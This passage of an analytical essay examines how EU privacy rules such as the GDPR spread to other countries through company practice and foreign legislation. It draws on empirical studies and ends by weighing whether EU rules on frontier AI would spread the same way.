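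Customers may also be poorly informed. People in Columbiana might refuse to pay for steel because they don't know that plastic is dangerous, or because they can't tell which widgets are safe. Their refusal is then weak evidence of what they would choose if they had the facts. If informed customers would value safety at $30 a unit, a rule that costs $20 a unit would leave them better off.

But a label might solve that problem while leaving plastic widgets on sale, as the European Court of Justice suggested for beer. Some informed people would still choose the cheaper product. Bradford acknowledges that many consumers in developing countries probably weigh safety against cost differently from Europeans.

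The military's engineers knew the difference between leaded and lead-free solder, and they still wanted the leaded kind. The case for overriding their choice has to rest on the harm lead does to other people, which the EU's legislators had already considered when they exempted military equipment.

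## What firms did after the GDPR

An electronics supplier needed a second production line to keep making leaded parts, but a website can estimate a visitor's location and show a different page much more cheaply. Yet Bradford thought EU rules spread especially strongly in data privacy, because global companies find it difficult and costly to handle Europeans' data separately. Google and Facebook seemed to confirm this in spring 2018, when they announced privacy changes for users everywhere just before the GDPR took effect. Three larger studies have since examined how other companies responded.

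### What the GDPR requires

Since 25 May 2018, companies subject to the GDPR have needed a legal ground for collecting, using or sharing personal data. Two common grounds are the person's consent and the company's "legitimate interests". To rely on consent, a company has to explain every use it intends, generally can't turn away people who refuse uses that the service doesn't need, and has to stop if someone withdraws consent. People can also make a company correct mistakes in their data, delete data it no longer needs, and hand over a copy that they can take to a competitor.

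American law is much looser than the GDPR. Frankenreiter explains that companies in the United States may generally use customers' data as they like if they accurately describe what they do with it, though California and a few other states have given customers additional rights.

Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €400 million. Before the GDPR, the maximum fine ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022).

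The GDPR binds companies in the EU even when their users live elsewhere. It also binds companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Regulators consider factors such as language, currency and marketing when deciding whether a foreign website is targeting Europeans. The GDPR generally doesn't apply when an American site deals with Americans, so changes in how such sites treat American users could show a de facto effect.

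### Contacts with outside companies

When someone opens a news site, the page usually contacts other companies' servers to load advertisements, measure traffic or play video. Each contact can give those companies information about the reader, and the GDPR can make the site jointly responsible for what they do with it.

Peukert and colleagues counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted, usually twice a month, from May 2017 to November 2018. They sorted the sites by where the owner was and whether the site had a European audience, which they judged from its web address, language and traffic. The table shows their estimates of the change immediately after the GDPR took effect:

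| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In the EU** | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| **In the EU** | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| **Elsewhere** | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| **Elsewhere** | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites in the last row, which make up 62% of the sample, cut their contacts with outside domains although EU law didn't require it. They contacted about 15 such domains on average, so the 2.2% fall was small, roughly one fewer contact for every three sites.

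The drop in websites' use of outside services also didn't last. Websites had been adding these services for years, and they soon resumed. By November 2018, the exempt sites were contacting more outside domains than they had just before the law took effect. Their use of third-party cookies returned to its earlier level by October, then fell again around the time Safari and Firefox began blocking more of them.

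We can't be sure that the GDPR caused the original drop, because any website in the world might have reacted to the law, which leaves no clear comparison group. But the timing suggests that it did, and two other findings support this. The drop wasn't confined to contacts with Facebook, which was in the middle of a privacy scandal, and piracy sites, which have little reason to worry about privacy law, showed no significant change.

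Peukert and colleagues conclude that exempt sites complied with the GDPR, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Dropping an advertising service gives a site's visitors a little more privacy, but it doesn't give them a right to see or delete their data. The change also came mostly from less popular sites, so it wasn't the result of the largest companies adopting a single global standard.

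### Google's larger share

Google gained market share after the GDPR even though websites used its services less. Peukert and colleagues defined a company's share as its portion of all contacts between websites and outside domains. Google's share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, while contacts with its services fell by about 2.4%.

Google can lose contacts with websites and still increase its share of them if other companies lose proportionally more. Suppose websites make 1,000 contacts, 297 of them (29.7%) with Google. If Google loses 7 and all the others together lose 27, Google has 290 of the remaining 966, or about 30%.

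Google's share rose most in analytics, which measures what visitors do on a site, gaining 1.4 percentage points from 39%. In advertising it gained 0.4 points from 27%, but it lost share in video players and in services that deliver content. A standard index of market concentration rose by 1.7%, but did not measurably change when Google was excluded. These changes over six months are small. An earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, which covered only the top sites in each country, found a 17% rise in concentration.

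Joint responsibility may explain why a privacy law would help the largest company. A website that could be liable for its analytics provider's mistakes has reason to choose one with a large legal staff. Google can also ask a person once for consent covering many of its products and move data between those products without passing it to another firm. A smaller company that relies on partners takes a legal risk each time it shares data.

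### What American privacy policies promised

Frankenreiter studied what companies promise in their privacy policies. These promises have some force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break them. The sample had 357 of the most visited websites in the United States, none of them run from the EU, and 336 sites for German or British users. Frankenreiter collected a copy of each policy for almost every week from November 2017 to October 2019.

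Between early April and early July 2018, the average length of the American policies grew 17%, from 3,405 words to 3,973, while the European policies grew by 60%. Over a third of the American sites added no new text, and only 18% rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook, whose policies were more than three-quarters new.

European and American sites may differ in other ways, so Frankenreiter also looked at 67 services that had both a European and an American policy. On average, the proportion of new text was 13.7 percentage points higher in the European policy.

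Even where American policies changed, some of the new text did not benefit Americans. Human coders checked 150 of them against nine GDPR requirements, most of them rights such as access and deletion. By October 2018, the policies met an average of 2.98 requirements for European users and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-two met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, while ten did so for Americans. In a sample of the European sites, the average had risen from 1.57 in April to 6.13 in October.

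Frankenreiter concludes that most American online services treat Europeans differently from other users. The hand-coded results support this only for sites that strengthened their protections after April 2018. Of all 150 policies, 58 (39%) favoured Europeans. At least 82 of the other 92 treated everyone alike but met fewer than half of the requirements. Equal treatment is therefore a poor sign of EU influence unless we also know how good the treatment was.

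### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) compared companies' policies for American and European users and found that 75% of companies used the same policy for both. The study covered 177 companies and compared their policies before and after the GDPR took effect, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*.

Frankenreiter's examples show how both findings can be right. Google and Facebook each had essentially one policy for everyone before the GDPR, and each replaced it with another single policy. Amazon's American, British and German sites had much the same policy until 22 May 2018, when Amazon changed only the European ones. The new European version suggests that Amazon stopped tracking emails there. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, gave its German site a new policy that set out users' GDPR rights at length, but left its American policy unchanged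 from August 2016 to January 2020.

Pinterest took a third approach. It updated the policy on its American site and listed rights to see, correct and delete data, but introduced the list with the words "If you're an EEA user, you can". (The EEA is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.) Americans could read about these rights but not use them. A study that counted identical texts would therefore group Pinterest with Google and Facebook, while one that compared the rights offered would group it with Amazon and WhatsApp.

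The two studies' figures are also closer than their conclusions. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found the same text at 75% of companies, and 61% of Frankenreiter's hand-coded American policies gave both groups equal protection. Peukert and colleagues' result is compatible with both studies, because a company could remove a tracker from its pages for everyone and still let only Europeans demand deletion. Frankenreiter expects changes to a site's structure to be harder to confine to one region than legal rights.

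A shared policy doesn't guarantee the same treatment. Facebook said in 2018 that it would use face recognition only if people turned it on. Europeans had to turn it on, but for many Americans Facebook enabled it automatically, according to an FTC complaint. The allegation was among those Facebook settled with the agency for $5 billion in 2019.

Companies can also withdraw rights they have extended to users outside the EU. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user request the deletion of their data. By January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

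### Cookie banners in 2026

More recent measurements suggest that many sites still treat Europeans differently. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites treated visitors from ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers on average for visitors from Germany and Spain than for those from countries outside the EU. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports averages of 4.2 connections per site for visitors in Germany and 11.7 for those in California.

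The sites' cookie banners, which tell visitors about tracking and often ask permission for it, followed a similar pattern. About 28% of sites showed one in every country, roughly as many showed none anywhere, and most of the rest showed them mainly to Europeans. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* calls this last approach a "Brussels shield" because it protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

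Even the 28% may overstate the EU's influence. Seven of the ten places studied had laws requiring consent for tracking cookies, according to Help Net Security, so some sites may have shown banners widely because of local laws. A connection to a tracker also shows only that the tracking company could have received data, not what it kept or what the website later passed on from its own servers.

*RegTrack* (2026) found a similar divide with a smaller sample. Among 118 sites hosted in the United States, between 61% and 64% showed a banner to visitors from France, Germany or Ireland, compared with 27% for visitors from Ohio and 31% for visitors from California. If every site that showed a banner to Ohioans also showed one to Europeans, roughly four in ten of the sites with a banner for Europeans also had one for Ohioans.

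### California's rights in other states

The California Consumer Privacy Act seems to have spread more readily within the United States. The act, in force since January 2020, lets Californians tell larger businesses not to sell their data and, since 2023, not to share it. A website subject to the law normally has to put an opt-out link on its home page, though it can accept an automatic signal from the visitor's browser instead.

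*Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) checked 1,016 websites for California's "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link twice a month from January to July 2023, viewing each site from California, Colorado, Illinois, Utah and Virginia. By the end, 581 sites showed the link in at least one state, and most of those showed it in all five. Illinois is the best test of whether sites extended the link voluntarily, because it had no comparable law, while Virginia's was already in force and Colorado's took effect that July.

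Many businesses that the law probably didn't cover also showed the link, and some sites offered it to people in Illinois, where the law didn't require it. Yet only 70% of the 496 sites that the law probably did cover had the link by the end of July, so some sites were failing to offer it to Californians as required.

An opt-out link shown to people in Illinois doesn't prove that they have the same rights as Californians. Tran and colleagues didn't test whether someone there could complete the opt-out process, or whether the company would then stop selling their data. Even Californians can't always rely on the link. Over 40% of the sites with one didn't meet the state's rules on its wording, position or appearance, and Disney paid $2.75 million to settle claims by California's attorney general that it had failed to honour opt-outs.

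California's link may have spread further than EU-style consent because websites lose less data by offering it. A site that gives everyone the European default loses data from all the people who ignore the banner, while a site that gives everyone California's link loses data only from people who find and use it. Help Net Security describes a test on 36 sites in which ignoring the banner, compared with accepting, cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California.

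Websites may also find it harder to tell visitors apart by state than by country. Frankenreiter raised that possibility in 2022, but suggested that websites might still find it worthwhile to treat states differently. Most websites evidently didn't do so for the opt-out link.

### Why some companies went further than the law

The evidence on companies' motives is strongest for reputation and professional networks inside companies. It is weaker for the cost of keeping two versions, at least for rights written into privacy policies, and very weak for fear of penalties.

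Frankenreiter used the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies to test the cost explanation, which predicts that smaller sites and sites with a larger share of European visitors are more likely to protect all users equally. The European share made no statistically significant difference, and larger sites were more likely than smaller ones to protect all users equally. An online shop with 10% European users and about 22 million monthly visitors had an estimated 24% chance of doing so, compared with 40% for a similar shop with 113 million monthly visitors.

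This counts against the cost explanation but doesn't refute it, because seventy sites is a small sample and separation may cost bigger companies more. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler consider their results consistent with the cost explanation, since companies were more likely to extend a GDPR protection to Americans if it was cheap to provide. But a company that wanted to look good would also start with the cheap protections.

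Reputation explains more of Frankenreiter's pattern than the cost of separate policies does. A dating site had an estimated 81% chance of extending its protections, compared with 24% for an online shop of the same size. Separate policies wouldn't obviously cost a dating site more, but its customers have a strong reason to care about privacy. A sample of 70 can't include many dating sites, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the difference.

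Reputation may also have mattered to the largest companies. Facebook announced its worldwide changes on 17 April 2018, a month after news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Frankenreiter suggests that such companies may have hoped to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed.

Companies might instead extend protections because they fear that the EU will fine them if a weaker American policy is found to cover a European. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for this. Legal risk can even discourage companies from extending protections, since the FTC may take action against a company that promises Americans more than it delivers. Fear of fines is a more plausible reason for the changes Peukert and colleagues saw on smaller websites. In 2018 it was unclear exactly which foreign sites the GDPR covered, and dropping a few outside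 services was an easy way to reduce the risk.

The strongest predictor in Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's study was whether a company had an office in the EU. They suggest that lawyers and privacy staff in those offices persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously, and share the expertise needed to follow it. This mechanism would differ from Bradford's because a company's own staff would spread the rule even when the company could afford separate policies.

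The GDPR covers data that a company handles in connection with the activities of an office in the EU, even if the data belong to people elsewhere. Some companies with EU offices may therefore have applied the GDPR to people outside the EU because the law required it, or because they were unsure where it stopped.

Companies' decisions to follow the GDPR in the United States could affect whether Americans get a similar law. Davis told NYU Law that federal legislation could be easier to pass if many companies already follow similar rules, but that reformers might also find it harder to argue that a law is needed.

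## How privacy laws spread between legislatures

Companies chose to give Americans few of the GDPR's rights, but legislatures in many other countries have since granted similar rights. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2021) reports that most recent national privacy laws follow the GDPR's model. The United States is the main exception, with no general federal privacy law. The states that have passed general privacy laws since 2018 have mostly copied one another.

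### Why legislatures copy

A government may copy a law because it has seen the law's results elsewhere. In 2003 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when a security breach exposed their data. The following year ChoicePoint, a data broker based in Atlanta, suffered a breach that affected nearly 145,000 people. It first told only 35,000 Californians, then told the rest after an outcry. Americans could now see that companies had been free to hide breaches where no law required disclosure, and by 2007 at least 36 states had breach laws. All fifty do now, and the EU borrowed the idea for the GDPR.

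A legislature may imitate a law with less study because it trusts the place the law comes from or finds the text convenient. In 2019 a North Dakota legislator proposed a privacy bill after watching a television report about the GDPR, but the bill took its definition of a covered business almost word for word from the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Chander and colleagues think this was partly because California's act is shorter. It runs to about 25 pages, while the GDPR has 99 articles and 173 explanatory recitals.

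Firms that already meet a foreign rule may also ask for it at home, as Vogel described. In 2018 Microsoft promised customers worldwide the main rights in the GDPR. It then promoted a bill in its home state of Washington that borrowed the GDPR's terms and required companies to assess privacy risks. The bill would have cost Microsoft little, but might have been expensive for local competitors that had never had to follow EU law. It passed the state senate by 46 votes to 1 in 2019, but failed to become law that year and again in 2020. Civil liberties and consumer groups, the "Baptists" in Yandle's terms, had opposed the 2019 version as too weak.

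Finally, a government can make access to its market depend on other countries' laws, which is what the EU does with personal data.

### Adequacy decisions

EU law restricts sending personal data abroad. A company can still do so by adopting contract clauses that the EU has approved, or binding rules for its whole corporate group, but both involve a lot of paperwork. The European Commission can also issue an adequacy decision, which is a finding that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data to any organisation in that country without adopting such clauses or rules.

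Adequacy depends on a country's law, unlike Northland's smoke limit, which let in any clean stove regardless of Southland's law. Even a very careful company therefore needs the paperwork if its government's rules are too weak. This gives companies a reason to want a stricter law at home. Chander and colleagues call adequacy a "deliberate legal export strategy".

*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a critical report published in January 2026 by the American think tank ITIF, cites research finding that adequacy increased countries' digital trade by up to 14%. Part of the gain came from trade with other countries that had adequacy decisions. ITIF counted 16 such decisions in force.

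Japan already had a data protection law when it sought an adequacy decision, but the European Commission wanted more protection for data arriving from Europe. Japan agreed to a set of Supplementary Rules, which the decision incorporates, and the Commission approved the arrangement in January 2019. The rules apply only to personal data received from the EU. If a Tokyo company holds one customer file transferred from France and another collected in Osaka, the extra protections cover only the French file. Japan thus changed its rules to satisfy the EU without giving its own residents the same protection.

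The United States had enough bargaining power to avoid even that much change. In 2000 it negotiated the Safe Harbor agreement, which let American companies receive European data if they certified each year that they followed a short list of principles. The EU's highest court struck down the agreement in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and struck down its replacement in 2020. The EU approved a third arrangement in 2023. During these negotiations Congress did pass one law, the Judicial Redress Act, but its purpose was to let Europeans sue the American government over misuse of their data.

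### Counting privacy laws

By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. Since then, an average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020.

The faster pace fits the idea that the GDPR encouraged other countries to legislate, but the total is a poor measure of EU influence. It depends on what counts as a privacy law, and Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, reached their lower figure at about the same time. Most of the laws also predate 2020. At 5.4 a year, only about 27 of Greenleaf's 172 countries have adopted one since then, and Sweden's law came more than two decades before the EU's first data protection directive.

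Similar laws may also share an older source. The GDPR and California's act both draw on the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of ideas from the 1970s that includes letting people see the records kept about them. The US Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies, draws on them too. A right of access in a new law therefore doesn't show that its drafters worked from the GDPR.

Counting the countries with privacy laws can also miss EU influence. Albania has had a data protection law since 2008, so its new law of 2024 did not add to the total. The new law states that it aligns Albania with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank that tracks the spread of EU rules. Albania also has another reason to align, because it wants to join the EU. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) found 12 new countries with privacy laws in 2023 and 2024, but concluded that revisions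 of existing laws now matter more than first laws.

### California's text and Virginia's

California's act began with Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who collected about 629,000 signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. Legislators feared the measure because they could hardly amend it once voters had approved it, so they hurriedly passed their own law in exchange for its withdrawal. The act passed in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and journalists called it "GDPR lite".

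Chander and colleagues argue that the nickname is misleading, because California didn't adopt the GDPR's requirement of a legal ground for using personal data. Its act mainly gives people rights to find out what companies hold, delete some of it and stop its sale. Virginia passed a third version, the Consumer Data Protection Act, in 2021. The table compares the three laws as first enacted:

| | GDPR | California, 2018 | Virginia, 2021 |
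|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Almost anyone who handles personal data | Businesses with over $25 million in revenue, data on 50,000 people, or half their revenue from selling data | Businesses with data on 100,000 people, or on 25,000 if over half their revenue comes from selling data |
| **Using data without a specific legal ground** | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, but sensitive data need consent |
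| **Right to correct mistakes** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **What counts as a sale** | No special rule | Exchange for money or anything else of value | Exchange for money |
| **Assessing risky uses in advance** | Required | Not required | Required |
| **Lawsuits by individuals** | Yes | Only over data breaches | No |

California's original privacy law and Virginia's each had protections the other lacked. Virginia's had weaker enforcement and restricted the trade in data less, since it didn't count swapping customer data for another firm's services as "selling" it. But it gave people a right to correct mistakes in their data, which California added only through a ballot measure in 2020.

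### Whether California or Brussels drove American laws

Chander and colleagues argue that California, more than the EU, prompted the wave of American privacy bills. The EU had regulated personal data since 1995 without any state following its example. After California acted, at least 17 other states considered or passed broad privacy laws in 2018 and 2019, and many of the bills reused California's text. Connecticut's bill required the same toll-free telephone number and "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. The main definition of personal information in the Massachusetts bill differed from California's by one word. No state proposed a full European-style law.

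The timing is weaker evidence than the wording, because the GDPR's much larger fines took effect only a month before California passed its act. Chander and colleagues accept that the GDPR helped in other ways. It drew attention to how little protection Americans had, and companies that had already paid to comply with it had less reason to fight a state law.

A bigger problem is that most of the copied bills failed. Connecticut replaced its bill with a task force. Nevada passed a law in 2019 that let people stop the sale of their data but gave them no right to see or delete it. Chander and colleagues expected California's act to become the minimum standard for American privacy law, but it hasn't.

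Later states preferred Virginia's version. All four states that passed privacy laws in 2026 (Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont) generally followed it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). They brought the total to 24, by National Law Review's count in *Adding to the Count* (2026). Legislatures mix their sources, so an exact tally of who copied whom would be misleading. Louisiana's law covers companies with over $25 million in revenue, as California's does. Maryland used Virginia's model but departed from it on how much data companies may collect.

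Virginia's law closely resembled the failed Washington bill that Microsoft had promoted. Both use the GDPR's distinction between "controllers", which decide how to use data, and "processors", which handle data for them. In Covington's *Alabama and Oklahoma Introduce Virginia-Style Privacy Laws* (2026), privacy lawyer Libbie Canter says state legislators like the Virginia model partly because it "borrows key principles from international data protection laws". California probably did most to put privacy on the states' agendas, but much of the text the states enacted draws more on European law than Chander and colleagues' study of the early bills suggests. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, an article in the California Law Review, questions whether either California's law or the GDPR explains why American proposals are so similar, and instead examines the social practices around privacy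 law.

### Weaker copies

Legislatures that copy a privacy law may adopt a weaker version of it. Nigeria modelled its 2019 data protection regulation on the GDPR but set the maximum fine at 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, half the EU's figure. In the United States, Republican legislatures have kept the structure of Virginia's law while adding exemptions and narrowing the definition of a sale, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026). Some also give companies a permanent right to fix a violation before they face a penalty. Alabama dropped the requirement to assess risky uses of data, according to Mondaq's *The Privacy Patchwork Grows*.

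Passing even a weak privacy law makes a state stricter than it was with none, so average strictness across states can rise even as the copied laws get weaker. Some states are also strengthening their existing laws. Democratic legislatures have been adding duties, and National Law Review reports that amendments passed in the first half of 2026 tended to make state laws stricter, especially on sensitive data.

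But a weak law can also replace a strong one. Chander and colleagues point out that many businesses came to see a federal privacy law as the least bad option because it could displace a growing number of different state laws, and they suggest that federal bills may be more a backlash against California's act than an embrace of it. If Congress passed a weak law that barred states from setting stricter rules, California's success in spreading privacy legislation would leave Californians with less protection. Congress hasn't yet passed one, though members introduced another broad bill, the SECURE Data Act, in 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (2026).

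### Whether the EU imposes its rules on poorer countries

ITIF calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries adopt them because they depend on European trade and investment, although they have no vote in Brussels and often can't afford the regulators that such laws need. Kenya is its most telling example. The EU supported Kenya's data protection bill and later praised the law as a model, and Kenya chose the European approach although the African Union had its own data protection convention. Yet when ITIF wrote, Kenya had no adequacy decision, and neither did India or South Africa. Of the 16 places that had one, ITIF classes only Argentina and Uruguay as part of the Global South.

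Countries may simply like the EU's rules. The legal scholar Paul Schwartz, whom Chander and colleagues quote, attributes the rules' spread partly to "success in the marketplace of ideas". CEPA thinks countries adopted European-style laws both because they shared Europe's concerns and because they wanted to keep data flowing. Kenya's government may have wanted its privacy law for its own sake, or it may have hoped for an adequacy decision, which it never received.

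ITIF's complaint about adequacy is stronger than its evidence of economic harm. It cites estimates that restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. Those figures can't measure the cost of copying the GDPR, which took effect only in 2018. ITIF also blames the GDPR for laws that make companies store data locally, but the GDPR restricts transfers without requiring companies to keep data in the EU.

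The EU has granted adequacy to Andorra and the Faroe Islands, so it does not reserve the status for major trading partners. But a government that pays for a new regulator in the hope of easier trade takes a risk, because the Commission alone decides whether the country's data protection is good enough.

### The EU's plan to loosen the GDPR

The EU is now considering whether to relax the law that many countries copied. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. Companies must now report most data breaches to regulators within 72 hours. The proposal would give them 96 hours and require them to report only breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. It would also let companies rely on "legitimate interests" to train AI systems on personal data, generally without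 asking for consent.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The EU's member governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). But they added an article on data in which codes replace people's names. Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to a research company and keeps the key. The records would remain personal data for the hospital, but they might not be for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients. Lewis Silkin says this reflects an existing ruling by the EU's highest court.

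Max Schrems, the campaigner whose lawsuits ended both earlier data agreements with the United States, calls the AI provision the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. His group, noyb, argues that it would presume that AI companies' interests outweigh people's privacy, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Under the less absolute wording quoted by The Irish Times, companies "may" process data for AI under the GDPR's existing clause on legitimate interests, which normally requires them to weigh those interests against people's rights. The provision's effect would depend on how strictly regulators and courts apply that test.

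None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate a final text. Parliament hadn't adopted its position when the governments agreed theirs. The Paypers reports that most members of the largest centre-right group have leaned towards loosening the rules, while the centre-left has tried to keep them as they are.

Countries with GDPR-style laws show little sign so far of following the EU's change of direction. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* describes continued growth in 2026, with new implementing rules in India and new regulators in Ecuador and Indonesia. Britain, which inherited the GDPR when it left the EU, began trying to relax its version years before the Omnibus, but DLA Piper's *Data Protection* describes the resulting reforms as incremental. Britain had a particular reason to be cautious because, according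 to ITIF, its adequacy decision is the only one with an expiry date.

A looser GDPR would lower the standard that other countries have to match for adequacy, so some could relax their laws without losing access to European data, but they wouldn't have to. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) points out in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that changing a definition in the GDPR can alter other EU laws that rely on it. In Kenya or Nigeria, though, the rules copied from the GDPR stay in force until the country's own government changes them.

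## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

The GDPR's main rights spread more through legislatures than through the market, because companies could cheaply offer Europeans privacy rights that they withheld from Americans. A frontier AI developer can also treat countries differently in some ways, for instance by showing a label only to European users, but training a second model for one market would cost far more. How far a rule on frontier AI spreads through the market therefore depends largely on which part of the product it governs.

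### Market size, enforcement and customers

The EU meets Bradford's condition on market size fairly well. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI products and that multinational companies dominated this market. When only a few companies compete, they can also more easily act together to adopt a rule worldwide, so that none loses customers to a rival whose product follows looser rules. Google, Facebook and other big technology companies did this with the EU's code of conduct on hate speech.

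On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's rules by evaluating AI models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with €10 billion in worldwide sales, €2 billion of them in the EU, could be fined up to €300 million. Losing access to the EU would cost it €2 billion in sales every year, so the power to restrict access is probably the bigger threat.

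It is less clear whether the Commission has enough staff and expertise. In a Taiwanese news report, udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel says nobody knows how the Commission will supervise the growing number of models above its threshold.

It is harder to judge whether the EU's or Illinois's rules are stricter, because each has requirements the other lacks. A company that wanted one set of practices everywhere would have to combine the two.

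Most customers can't easily escape the EU's rules, though a manufacturer might build its next factory elsewhere if European rules on AI in machinery were too burdensome. Siegmann and Anderljung expected customers to become less sensitive to price and quality as businesses built AI into their work and found it harder to go back to human labour.

### What a separate version would require

Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a product into two versions early in development "early forking". The earlier the split, the more work the company has to do twice.

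Suppose the developer with €10 billion in sales would lose €200 million a year in profit outside the EU if it applied a new EU rule everywhere. If a separate EU version requires training and running a second model for €1 billion a year, the company applies the rule everywhere. If a separate version only requires switching on a filter for EU users, at €5 million a year, the company applies the rule only in the EU.

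Under a rule on **training data**, separate versions of a model would have to diverge at the earliest stage of development. If the EU banned material that other countries allowed, a separate version would need its own dataset and training run, and that expense discourages companies from making one. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and add that the computation used for the most advanced models had been doubling about every six months. But some data rules would push companies towards separate versions. If the EU required developers to train only on European data, they would have little reason to sell the resulting model in Asia.

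Other rules concern how the **trained model** behaves. A company may be able to meet them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. It can then make a separate version with another round of fine-tuning instead of training a new model, although it still has to test and maintain both versions. Siegmann and Anderljung left open whether fine-tuning and filters would satisfy the EU. If these methods are enough, developers have much less reason to change the underlying model for everyone.

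**Safety tests before release** are hard to confine to one country. If a test finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the finding is true of every copy. Once a company has tested a model for the EU, it has nothing to gain from a separate, untested version for Americans. But it can release the model in America before the tests are finished and launch in Europe afterward. So a testing rule fully protects Americans only if the company waits to launch everywhere at once.

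Protection against theft is even harder to divide, since a thief who steals the American copy gets the same model.

Companies don't need separate versions of their published safety documents for different countries. Anyone can read the documents online, and a company that blocked American readers would gain little and look suspicious. But a company can publish a document worldwide without following the same practices everywhere. It could state that a safeguard applies only in the EU, as Pinterest did with its privacy rights. Confidential reports to a regulator don't reach other countries unless someone shares them.

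**Safeguards at deployment** include filters that block dangerous requests and staff who review suspicious use. A company that varies them by country has to work out where each user is and apply the right settings. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, because regulators would probably accept a reasonable effort such as checking IP addresses. Tesla similarly used an update to restrict its driver-assistance software in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged. Human review is also expensive to extend to other countries, because its cost rises with the number of users. But a developer that sells access to other businesses may not know where those businesses' customers are, and might prefer one setting for everyone.

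A company can show every website visitor a label saying that they are talking to a chatbot, or show it only to Europeans, and both options are almost free. Cost therefore doesn't determine which option the company chooses, and its view of what its customers want may matter more.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* in June 2022 that the effect would be limited. Siegmann and Anderljung published a more confident forecast two months later. Both analysed drafts of the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later. The forecasts are therefore more useful for their reasoning than as predictions about frontier AI.

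The proposal mainly regulated "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices, because companies usually design one device for the whole world and would have to pay for new clinical studies if they changed it. They expected little effect on credit scoring, which national or regional companies usually provide.

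They also saw that the high-risk rules might affect general-purpose models indirectly. A company that used GPT-3 to summarise job applications would have to make its hiring system comply, and might pay OpenAI to make the underlying model suitable. But a developer could refuse such business, and OpenAI's guidelines already barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who was eligible for credit, jobs or housing.

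On the de jure effect, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's requirements could become the accepted standard for responsible AI development, partly because the EU was acting early and promoting its approach abroad. They expected smaller countries that traded heavily with the EU to be the most likely to copy them, especially if they had no large AI companies to object. China seemed more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act, because it had often used EU laws as models. They thought a similar US federal law was very unlikely, but that California might pass one and companies might then lobby Congress for a national version. Evidence for this kind of lobbying was thin, and they knew of only one EU regulation, on environmental management and audits, that had spread to other countries' laws because companies already followed it.

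Engler agreed that the Act would affect products such as medical devices worldwide, but expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards. The EU could insist on having rules, but it would not decide their content alone.

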